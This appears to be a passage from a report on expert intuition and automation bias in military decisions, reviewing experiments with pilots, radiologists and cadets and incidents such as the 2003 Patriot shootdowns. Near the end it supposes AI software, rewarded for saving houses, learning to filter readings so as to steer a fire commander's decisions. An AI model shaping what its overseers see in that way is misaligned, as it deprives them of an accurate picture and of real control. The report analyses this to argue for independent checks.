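Forecasting world events may also be more learnable than Kahneman and Klein implied when they treated long-term political forecasts as close to impossible. Members of the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence research agency, were exceptionally well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities closely matched how often things happened. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*, a study of pandemic forecasts, reports that the team credited its training, incentives and way of working together. Their success shows that practice can build skill at some questions that look hopeless, but these forecasters weren't deciding in seconds, so it doesn't show that a commander's hunch about an enemy's plans is any good.

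### Where formulas do better

Meehl's result has held up. Kahneman and Klein report that Grove and colleagues (2000) compared human with mechanical judgment across 136 studies, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were better in 63 studies, there was no difference in 65, and the humans were better in only 8.

Kahneman and Klein read this more narrowly than a supporter of the argument from speed, who might take it as a reason to let commanders defer. The studies mostly concerned noisy or very complex problems, such as predicting suicide attempts or job turnover, where each cue is weak. A formula can find weak cues and apply them consistently, while a person gets distracted or weights the cues differently from one case to the next. When a cue is simple and strong, people usually find it. Formulas also do better in highly predictable work where a person's only mistakes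 are lapses of attention.

Designers of a reliable formula need a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome, confidence that they have included the right variables, and conditions stable enough that the formula won't become obsolete. Loan applications meet these requirements, so lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgment with formulas. War often does not meet them. If a headquarters seldom learns whether its targets were what it thought they were, its officers can't learn from experience, and it can't supply good data for training or checking a machine. So when an officer's quick judgment on some task is untrustworthy, the software's output may not be better.

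Formulas can outperform human judges even when deception is involved. Detecting people who fake an illness (malingering) was one of the tasks in Grove's collection on which formulas had a large advantage.

### Is warfare a high-validity environment?

Kahneman and Klein list warfare and poker as environments that are both highly valid and very uncertain, meaning that good moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. They do so in one sentence and give no evidence that warfare fits this description.

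Poker is the easier case. The deck stays the same, a serious player sees thousands of hands, and each hand produces a winner within minutes. Players bluff, but within fixed rules, and they can learn how often their opponents do it. Deception alone therefore does not make an environment low in validity.

In war, an enemy can fake some cues much more easily than others. An attacking pilot can transmit a civilian code with almost no effort, but he must come within weapons range to attack, so his aircraft's distance from the ship remains informative even when he is trying to mislead its crew. An officer who relies on cues that are hard to fake has some protection. The AEGIS captain who faced the two F-4s used both kinds, since he set a minimum range inside which he would engage regardless of what he thought the pilots intended.

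Competition may also reduce the advantage that skill gives. Larrick and Feiler describe professional American football teams, which all judge young players far better than amateurs do but no better than one another. They compare such contests to an arms race in which everyone has to acquire expertise just to stay level. If war works the same way, trained officers would still beat untrained ones, but widely known cues would lose their value as the enemy learned to avoid giving them.

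New weapons make past experience unreliable more suddenly. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters who enter a skyscraper without knowing that the heat shielding on its structural supports is damaged, so their experience of how long a tall building stands in a fire no longer applies. The chiefs at the pumping station knew at once that they had never seen such a fire. But a new drone or missile may look like an old one until it behaves differently, and the officers who first meet it may feel no doubt.

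Rare feedback is probably the most serious problem for the classification. Many officers serve for years without fighting, and a commander who does fight may take a long time to learn that he has misunderstood the war. In the McKinsey interview, Klein praised a lieutenant general in Iraq who kept challenging his own assumptions during his first year there and finished it with a completely different view of how to do things. Klein told the story as an example of good leadership, but it also shows that a senior officer arrived without reliable intuitions about that war and needed most of a year to develop them.

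Kahneman and Klein's remark is reasonable for some fighting tasks but too broad as a description of war. Because people can be expert at some tasks in their field and not at others, it makes more sense to apply the two conditions to each task separately.

### Four military tasks

The grades below are inferences from the two conditions and the studies of officers, because nobody has measured success rates for these tasks in war.

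| Task | Are there valid cues? | Is there practice with quick, clear feedback? | How far to trust a fast judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon leader exchanging fire with the enemy | Mostly. He can hear the gunfire and see the ground, though an ambush depends on misleading him | Often in exercises, seldom in combat | Fairly far for immediate moves, less for the enemy's wider plan or a new weapon |
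| Air-defence officer classifying a track | Good for ordinary traffic, weak when features conflict or the enemy imitates civilians | Plenty with harmless aircraft, very little with real attackers outside simulators | Far for routine tracks, and cautiously for ambiguous ones |
| Officer approving machine-nominated targets | Good for recognising equipment in a clear image, poor for judging who people are or what they intend | Many decisions, but late and partial news of the results | Not far, unless the officer has separate information and someone checks the results |
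| Commander choosing among campaign plans | Weak, since each campaign is different | Almost none, and the outcome has many causes | Very little, but there is usually time to deliberate |

Quick judgment has the best support in the first two tasks, which also allow the least time. This helps those who resist the argument from speed. Platoon leaders and air-defence officers can practise until they recognise common situations, and later events often show whether they were right. Their quick judgment is less well supported when they face a rare hostile or ambiguous aircraft. If an unidentified aircraft flies away, officers learn little because they never find out what the pilot intended.

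The officer approving targets is in a worse position, partly because the work feels like something he is good at. Deciding whether a vehicle carries launch tubes resembles photo interpretation. Deciding whether the men beside it are fighters, or whether a family lives in the building behind, means judging people's behaviour, which experts do poorly. He may see an explosion soon afterwards, but he can't tell from it who was inside, and he learns nothing about the targets he refused. If his side counts everyone killed at an approved target as an enemy, every strike will seem to confirm his judgment, as every new case of typhoid did for the doctor. An officer could approve hundreds of targets this way and grow more confident without getting any better at judging them.

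The time pressure in this third task also differs, because a headquarters often sets its own number of strikes a day. When it does, commanders can slow the approvals down, whereas an air-defence officer must decide before the missile arrives.

Even Klein and Kahneman differ somewhat on large business decisions, the closest thing to campaign plans that they discuss. When McKinsey asked about such decisions, Klein said that they were not high-validity situations but had enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier of intuition about unique problems, and worried that leaders overlook whole parts of a problem, such as what competitors might be doing. Forecasts of what people will do in a conflict are often wrong even when experts follow a structured procedure. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes one in which experts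 rate how closely past cases resemble the present one, which raised their accuracy in predicting decisions in eight conflicts from 32% to 46%.

Both men recommend Klein's "premortem" for large plans. The staff imagine that the plan has already failed, and each person takes two minutes to write down why. That is too long for a ship's crew under attack, but it would hardly delay a campaign.

### Judgments whose reasons an officer cannot state

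An officer who meets both conditions may still be unable to explain a decision. Kahneman and Klein accept that skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them. According to Larrick and Feiler, this is normal because practice makes a learner's conscious steps automatic, and experts' descriptions of their own methods are often incomplete or wrong. Someone can fairly object that such a judgment is useless for accountability, and that "it looked wrong to me" is not an adequate reason to kill someone. A superior can't check the judgment, and a court can't tell whether it came from skill, a guess or prejudice against the people in the picture.

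The objection does not show that the officer failed to exercise substantive judgment, because a person can have grounds for a judgment before being able to name them, as the nurses did. An officer who deferred to a machine could defend himself more easily in court by saying that the system had marked the target. But he would be giving a reason to trust the system, and he might know nothing about the target itself.

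Researchers can often recover the cues afterwards, as Crandall and Getchell-Reiter did by going through particular cases with the nurses. Their method would suit an inquiry after a strike. However, as in the fire interviews, the reasons people give afterwards may not be the ones that guided them, and an officer facing punishment has a motive to invent reasons. The nurses' cues became more credible when nurses at a second hospital confirmed them. An officer's account of a single night can't be tested that way, although a recording of what he saw would help.

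Stated reasons are also weaker evidence of good judgment than the objection assumes. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and eloquently from the stars to human behaviour but is no more accurate for it. Kahneman and Klein instead propose examining the environment and the person's history of learning it. A superior can do that in advance by asking whether the task has reliable cues, how many cases this officer has judged, and how soon he learned the results. The answers could justify giving him the authority to decide quickly, but they would not justify the strike that went wrong, because an officer with a good record can still make a bad decision, and an inquiry has to consider the decision.

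The strength of the objection depends on what the officer wants to do. The captain above the basement fire could not say what was wrong when he ordered his men out, and he was right not to wait until he could. If he had been mistaken, the crew would have lost some time and perhaps the house. Armed forces could treat an officer's unexplained doubt as enough reason to delay a strike, and still require grounds he can state, such as launch tubes visible on the vehicle, before he approves one. This would work well for most planned targets but less well for a ship that may be under attack. Members of the *Stark*'s crew died after their captain held his fire, and an officer in that position may have to act on a recognition that he can only explain later.

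## Experiments and accidents in which people decide with automated advice

The fire captains and AEGIS officers in the studies had to reach their own answers. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested what happens when a machine supplies an answer, starting with airline pilots.

### Two errors in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term automation bias, divided it into two errors. People make an error of commission when they follow an automated aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that the bias erodes a user's meaningful control of an AI system. The two errors do this differently. An officer who approves a strike on a lorry that the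 system has marked as a rocket launcher makes an error of commission. If he overlooks a real launcher because the system drew no box around it, he makes an error of omission, and he had no recommendation to reject.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots experienced with highly automated cockpits in a flight simulator. At several points the automation wrongly entered an instruction from air traffic control, such as a new altitude, and the instruments showed the mistake. The pilots missed more than half of these failures. Later in the flight, a message falsely warned of an engine fire while the engine's other instruments showed nothing abnormal. All the pilots who got the warning shut the engine down.

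Afterwards, the pilots said that such a message would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire, and about two-thirds of them remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. They did not describe shutting down the engine as a precaution, though it can be a sensible one, since an airliner can fly with one engine shut down and a real fire can kill everyone on board. The false memories also matter for the fire research, because Klein's team relied on officers' memories of the cues they had noticed.

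In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simpler flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had an aid that was usually right. Students without the aid responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with it responded to only 59% of the events it failed to report. When its advice contradicted the gauges, they followed it about 65% of the time, though they could have refused it without penalty.

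### What experience did and did not prevent

Pilots with more flying experience were no better at catching the failures. Those who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation made fewer errors and checked the instruments more often. However, telling some pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, so an armed force might not get the same benefit by reminding officers that they are responsible.

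In a follow-up experiment, crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, perhaps because learning to check a recommendation is easier than learning to check for one that never appeared.

Experience helped more in an experiment on reading breast X-rays. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each image and told them it came from an AI system. They deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

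| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists read the image correctly about twice as often as the others, but still less than half the time. These results suggest that a skilled officer may also fail to notice when the machine is wrong, because skill at reading cues helps only if the expert reads them before settling on an answer.

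*What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 300 recommendations and found them all correct has learned that checking is a waste of time. He is right for most purposes, but he may approve the 301st without any reasons of his own.

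### Time pressure and advice together

According to the weak form of the argument from speed, people go along with a machine more often when they have less time. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports an experiment that tested this by giving the same people right and wrong advice, with and without a tight deadline. The 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI system's.

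The experts did better overall with the AI, but they had an automation bias rate of 7%, which counts cases where wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make them worse, because hurried experts relied more heavily on the wrong advice when they followed it. The study therefore supports only part of the weak form, though with 28 participants it could have missed a modest rise in frequency.

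Time pressure may affect people differently. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. The deadline changed which kinds of help were useful, and a person's general tendency to over-rely on the AI was a key predictor of how that person used the help. Before a war, a headquarters could find out which of its officers have this tendency by slipping wrong recommendations into exercises.

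The form of the advice also matters. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly a simulator into icing. Wing and tail icing can both cause a stall, but they require opposite responses. One version of a decision aid showed where the ice was, and another showed what to do. Both helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, especially with the version that gave instructions. These results support the naval researchers who preferred status displays to command displays.

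Instructions do have advantages in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 35 medical staff made decisions about patients with serious injuries. They were more likely to decide correctly with information and a recommendation from an AI system than with no AI support, but they disagreed sharply about whether they wanted recommendations. Adding reasons to a recommendation is not a dependable safeguard, since earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether explanations reduce or increase people's reliance on wrong advice.

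The number of things a person supervises can matter as much as the pace of decisions. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe a simulation in which operators controlled several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Their performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, whether new targets appeared every two minutes or every four. Giving each operator fewer missiles would have helped, but slowing the flow of decisions might not have.

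### Answering before or after seeing the advice

An officer who must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice has at least formed a view that the advice could contradict. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who had to record a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They found the advice less useful but took no longer.

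So answering first made these radiologists more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who has just written down an answer may defend it, as the chess masters may have done. The pathologists also answered first, which may partly explain why their automation bias rate was much lower than the mammography results would suggest.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people, comparing ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that required them to decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did, but participants liked them least, which is a practical problem in any force that lets its users choose the software.

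Whether a commander has time to judge a situation before seeing the system's answer depends on the task. The officer who looks at a vehicle on a drone feed for four seconds could do so before the system's label appears. A crew defending a ship against a missile that only the radar has detected can't, because they first learn of the missile from the system's report.

### Cadets, soldiers and senior officers

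Most participants in these experiments were civilians, but *What is Human in Judgment?* reports an experiment from May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The cadets used the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually got advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test in 2022.

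On the easier aircraft, where everyone could see all they needed, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and with only seconds to decide they mostly kept their own answers.

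The researchers credit military training as a likely cause but do not claim to have proved it. Skill may be part of the explanation. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52%. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians did barely better than chance and had little basis for rejecting advice. However, people who had done better in practice were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers controlled for group.

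The same experiment also measured the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. The researchers report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched their answers to match it, and the 516 cadet rounds in the calculation are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of those rounds, the cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. The count seems more likely to include cadets who already had the right answer when the AI agreed with them.

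The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the description gave the cadets no information about the aircraft in front of them. The researchers interpret the difference as well-judged trust. Outside an experiment it would be, though an officer who relies on such a description is also relying on whoever wrote it.

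The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overrate it. The finding suggests that a short introductory course on AI could leave an officer more likely to defer to it than no course.

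A much larger military experiment found too little reliance on AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes how researchers built a detailed replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Aversion fell when the system explained its recommendations. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the researchers add that more detailed information removed the gap between the groups in the experiment. They found no automation bias but warn that this is a single study with clear limitations.

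The gap seems to be the one between AI and human intelligence. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which appears to describe the same project, sets out a plan to compare the two. If soldiers approve fewer strikes when a machine proposes them than when an analyst does, they trust the machine less, but that does not show that they can tell a wrong target from a right one. A soldier who approves 60% of the machine's targets and 70% of the analyst's without examining any is averse to algorithms but exercises no judgment. Participants who refused a simulated strike also did not have to explain the refusal to a superior who wanted more targets.

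Press reports early in the Gaza war described Israeli officers approving targets from an AI system called Lavender within seconds, which seems to contradict the experiment. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, later reporting suggests that the early reports were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision when they set that level, and an experiment on individual approvals would not detect that decision.

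Senior American officers also say they are cautious. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled military technology, with its features varied at random, and said how far they trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when a human kept some control, 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous, and 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest.

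Lushenko thinks these results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. They do contradict it as a description of attitudes, but the officers had no advice to accept or reject, and he acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the strains of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep. The airline pilots also believed they would never shut down an engine because of one message.

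Evidence on officers using language models is weaker still. The US Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* is an officer-written case study of a system called Donovan, whose weaknesses include calculation and reasoning about geography. It proposes using war games in military schools as a stress test. Without a controlled trial, it cannot show how often an officer would catch a mistake in calculation or geography in a fluent staff paper.

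*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who know less than the machine therefore often overrule it when they shouldn't, or at least fail to use it well, so the experiments as a whole do not show that people generally trust machines too much. Skill seems to help people decide when to take advice as well as make their own judgments.

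The table shows whether the participants in each main study had information of their own, could have rejected the advice, and were skilled at the task.

| Study | Own information? | Able to reject? | Skilled at the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, pilots | Yes, on other instruments | Yes | Yes |
| Skitka and colleagues, students | Yes, on reliable gauges | Yes | Only brief training |
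| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | Yes, the image | Yes | From novice to very experienced |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists | Yes, the image | Yes, but sometimes in a hurry | Yes |
| *What is Human in Judgment?*, cadets | Yes, on the easier aircraft | Yes, after answering first | Partly |
| *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel | Only what the replica displayed | Yes | Military experience, in simulated cases |
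| Lushenko, senior officers | No real case to judge | No advice to reject | Long service, but no task |

In the first four studies, people had everything they needed to make a substantive judgment, but some still deferred to the automated advice. Most of these people were not in a hurry, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army missile system that protects troops and bases against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to base and killed both of its crew. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a hostile radar was targeting him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot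 battery.

Cummings and colleagues explain that the Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the computer decides and the operator has about 15 seconds to veto it. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode. Patriot radars displayed false targets when several batteries were close together. Cummings and colleagues argue that 15 seconds was not enough for an operator to rule out a false target and also check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. The Army later admitted that it had no standard for Patriot training and that operators commonly lost track of aircraft. It described its soldiers as "100% reliant" on the system.

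The British inquiry into the Tornado, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in 2004, gives a less mechanical account. The Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of how it was descending. The system sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. The crew believed they were under attack and launched. They had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had covered generic threats, but not the threats in Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

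The answers to the three questions are discouraging here. The crew had almost no information of their own, since all their evidence of an attack came from the machine. They could have held their fire, but their training had made that seem like the dangerous choice. They were competent at operating a Patriot, but that did not mean they could tell a returning aircraft from an incoming missile. They had little time, but most of the fire officers had decided at least as quickly.

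The crew also faced a threat that was rare compared with friendly traffic. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot units. With millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, even a very low failure rate was likely to kill someone. The board found that operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system, and recommended giving them more involvement and control.

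### How Patriot and AEGIS crews learned to supervise automation

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, spent years studying the Patriot and looked into the shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he blamed an uncritical trust in automation that the Army had encouraged. The Army had gradually given the computer more of the work and treated the crew's remaining work as simple monitoring. He thinks this was a mistake, because people are bad at watching a reliable system for hours and then stepping in during the few seconds when it fails. Stepping in requires more expertise than running the system by hand, yet Patriot training consisted largely of drills on set routines.

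The Navy prepared its AEGIS crews differently. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, compares the two services in *Army of None* (2018). AEGIS officers, he writes, draft rules called doctrine statements, which set the kinds of track the system may engage and how much approval it needs. The captain approves the rules, and the crew tests them before relying on them. The fully automatic settings are for an attack too large or too fast for people to handle. A crew that has written and tested the rules knows what the system will do and why. Patriot crews had far less say over how their system behaved. In Scharre's account of the F/A-18, a commander who thought a ballistic missile was coming ordered the launchers to be ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode.

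Kahn and colleagues also study Army and Navy air-defence incidents, and they recommend training, design and better procedures to reduce automation bias. The comparison between the two services has limits. A cruiser's captain has his own ship and a large, experienced team, while the Army had to staff dozens of batteries. Patriot crews also faced ballistic missiles, which leave less time than most aircraft do. The Navy learned some of its caution from the *Vincennes*. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites that case as algorithm aversion, on the grounds that the crew rejected AEGIS's identification of the airliner as civilian, but AEGIS had left the identification to the crew.

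The experiments also differ from the shootdowns in who decided how far to trust the machine. The pilots, radiologists and cadets each chose for themselves, while the Patriot crews had learned that trusting it was their job. *What is Human in Judgment?* makes the same distinction and attributes the error to senior officers if they wrote standing procedures that tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The paper suggests testing this with teams in a laboratory. Such a test would need a condition in which a superior has told the team to engage early, because the cadets had no reason to fear the consequences of saying no.

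## How an AI-built operational picture changes the cues that experts use

The pilots and radiologists who followed bad advice had the evidence against it in front of them, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado got almost everything it knew about the aircraft from the system that had misclassified it. A commander who works from an AI-built operational picture is closer to the Patriot crew's position, because software selects which parts of the fight he sees and he can recognise a situation only from the cues he receives.

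### A model that includes the technology

According to Shattuck and Miller (2006), in *Extending Naturalistic Decision Making to Complex Organizations*, researchers in naturalistic decision making had concentrated on people and neglected the technology that shapes what people perceive. Their "dynamic model of situated cognition" follows information through six stages:

1. what is really there, or ground truth;
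2. what the sensors detect;
3. what the commander's workstation displays;
4. what the commander perceives;
5. what he takes it to mean;
6. what he predicts will happen next.

The recognition-primed decision model covers only the last three of the six stages. Commanders perceive cues at the fourth stage, recognise the situation at the fifth and form expectancies at the sixth. The first three stages limit the information they can apply their experience to. Sensors may be too few, too weak or broken, and an enemy may fool them. Software that combines or filters the data can then add errors. Commanders usually don't know where the gaps are, so they can't tell how far their understanding is from the facts.

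A commander's expectations also affect which data he collects. If he predicts that an enemy unit will move north, he can send a drone to look, and its pictures will show whether he was right. But he may also start looking mainly for data that fit what he already believes.

Shattuck and Miller applied the model to an accident off Hawaii in February 2001. The American submarine *Greeneville*, demonstrating an emergency ascent to civilian guests, surfaced under the Japanese vessel *Ehime Maru* and sank it, killing nine people. The submarine's sensors had detected that the ship was getting closer, but a screen that should have repeated the sonar data in the control room was broken, so the information stopped at the second stage. The screen was not the only cause, and the submarine was also running half an hour late. A filter that drops one contact is harder to notice than a broken screen, because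 the rest of the picture looks normal.

The model is useful for tracing where information was lost, but Shattuck and Miller did not test any predictions with it. It also predates software that does more than detect and display. A program that labels a group of vehicles "preparing to attack" does some of the understanding and predicting that the model leaves to the commander, so at the third stage he receives a conclusion instead of cues.

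### From the ground to the commander

Suppose a drone films a lorry beside a barn, and software turns the film into a recommendation to strike. Current systems can perform each of these steps.

| Step | What the system does | What an expert may no longer see | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Films the yard from several kilometres away for ten minutes | Sounds, smells, and what happened before and after the film | A view of a place no officer could safely visit, even at night |
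| Detection | Draws a box round the lorry | Whatever it leaves unboxed, and anything that ought to be there but isn't | Objects that a tired person would miss |
| Classification | Labels the lorry "rocket launcher, 87%" | Texture, such as rust, mud and how the tubes sit on the frame | The same standard for every image |
| Fusion | Joins the film to a radio intercept and an old report about the farm | Which source supports which claim, and where they disagree | Links between reports that separate sections hold |
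| Ranking | Puts the lorry fourth in a list of sixty | The items below the cut, and the order in which events happened | The most urgent items first |
| Summary | Writes two sentences about the farm | Doubts, minority views and earlier versions of the label | An hour of reporting in a few seconds |
| Recommendation | Proposes a weapon and a time | The other choices, including waiting | A workable option, ready to check |

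An officer who reads a label can't see what the software based it on. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College Press, describes a classifier that was very good at telling huskies from wolves, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background. Someone who received only the word "husky" would have no reason to think about the snow, which anyone looking at the pictures could see. Similarly, the software may have labelled the lorry a launcher because of its tubes, or because the launchers in its training images often stood beside barns.

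Experts also notice what is missing. A farmyard with a rocket launcher but no guards, fuel or wheel ruts ought to make an officer suspicious. On a display, however, an empty patch of map may mean that nothing is there, that no sensor looked, or that the software found something and scored it too low to show. The software may also be bad at weighing evidence against a target. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes an after-action report on the Gospel, a targeting system that Israel used in its 2021 conflict in Gaza. The developers had plenty of examples of targets to train it on, but they lacked data on the things that human analysts had examined and rejected as targets, which would have contained the features that should count against a strike.

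Disagreement between sources is another cue, and fusion can hide it. Pfaff describes a method called object-based production, in which everything known about a person, place or thing goes into one digital "bucket". Officers who look only at the map see one symbol. They can still find the disagreement by opening the bucket, if the system records where each item came from. Under the older methods, Pfaff writes, staff sections compared their findings through "time-consuming cross talk", which gave the enemy time to act. But those conversations also gave someone a chance to say that the radio intercept did not fit the film.

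The naval studies found that officers learned more from changes in an aircraft's behaviour than from its position at any one moment. Changes in a label are likewise more informative than the label at any one moment. If the software labelled the lorry a farm vehicle until two minutes ago and has changed the label twice, an officer should be wary, but he will not know about the changes if the screen shows only the latest label.

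A summary can also hide uncertainty. Suppose the lorry has an 87% chance of being a launcher, and the radio intercept has an 80% chance of having come from this farm. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both claims are true is 0.87 × 0.80, or about 70%. An officer who reads "launcher, in radio contact with its battery" can't see that there is about a 30% chance that at least one of those claims is wrong. Shattuck and Miller separate accuracy from certainty because a commander can be certain of a wrong assessment or unsure of a right one. A tidy summary can make him more certain without making him more accurate.

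Users also remove cues when they choose what to display. Shattuck and Miller report a military experiment in which a command system produced more than 9,000 alerts in 90 minutes. The four people in the command vehicle had each set their own display preferences. Only a few hundred alerts reached any screen, many of them appeared on several screens, and nobody saw thousands of others, some of them vital. Some filtering was necessary because no officer could have read 9,000 alerts, but none of the four knew what their combined settings had left out. A good ranking system would choose alerts better than four people's separate preferences, but its users still wouldn't know what it had left out.

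### When no expectancy fails

Fast recognition is safe partly because experts can notice and correct their own misreadings. The captain above the basement fire got his crew out because the heat, the quiet and the water's weak effect on the flames did not fit a routine house fire.

Suppose he had been directing the crew from a vehicle outside. His display shows the flames, the crew's positions and the flow of water, and he can hear the crew's microphones. The firefighters' masks also send temperature readings to the software. These sensors sometimes fail and give absurdly high values, so the software's designers have programmed it to discard readings that are far too high for the size of the visible fire. As a result, the heat never appears on his screen.

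The commander has the same experience as before and still sees that the water isn't working. He may also notice the quiet. But a badly aimed hose would explain the first cue, and a closed door might explain the second. The heat was the hardest cue to explain away. Without the heat reading, he may well order another spray and have his crew on the floor when it gives way. The filter removed the reading because it didn't fit the pattern of a small fire, which is the same reason it would have warned him.

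The captain in this example would have acted differently if the display had shown the heat. In that narrow sense he judged for himself, but he could respond only to the facts that the filter let through, which did not include the room's temperature.

An ordinary design error caused the gap here, but an enemy could produce the same picture by tampering with the sensors or feeding them false signals. The software could also produce it by steering its user. If its developers had rewarded it for saving houses, for example, it might have learned to show the readings that persuade commanders to keep crews inside. This last case is hypothetical, and it need not involve any intention to deceive. The three cases look identical to the captain, because in each he sees an ordinary fire that is slow to go out.

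They call for different precautions, however. Random faults sometimes remove an important cue and sometimes a trivial one, so a test of average accuracy gives a fair idea of the danger, and a second sensor helps. An enemy will target the cue that would have given him away, so a system that was right 99% of the time in tests can be wrong on the one occasion someone has planned around it. Here a second sensor helps only if the enemy has not fooled it too. To guard against software that steers him, the captain needs information that reaches him by another route, such as a firefighter telling him over the radio that the room is unbearable.

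Commanders had to rely on second-hand accounts long before AI. The senior commanders at the forest fire recognised situations from other people's reports, and the crew of the *Vincennes* gave their captain a false picture. But a commander can ask a lookout how sure he is, and he learns over time whose reports to discount, which Shattuck and Miller's model includes among the things that experience teaches. He can do the same with software only if it displays how uncertain its outputs are and he finds out when it was wrong.

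### The case for an AI-built picture

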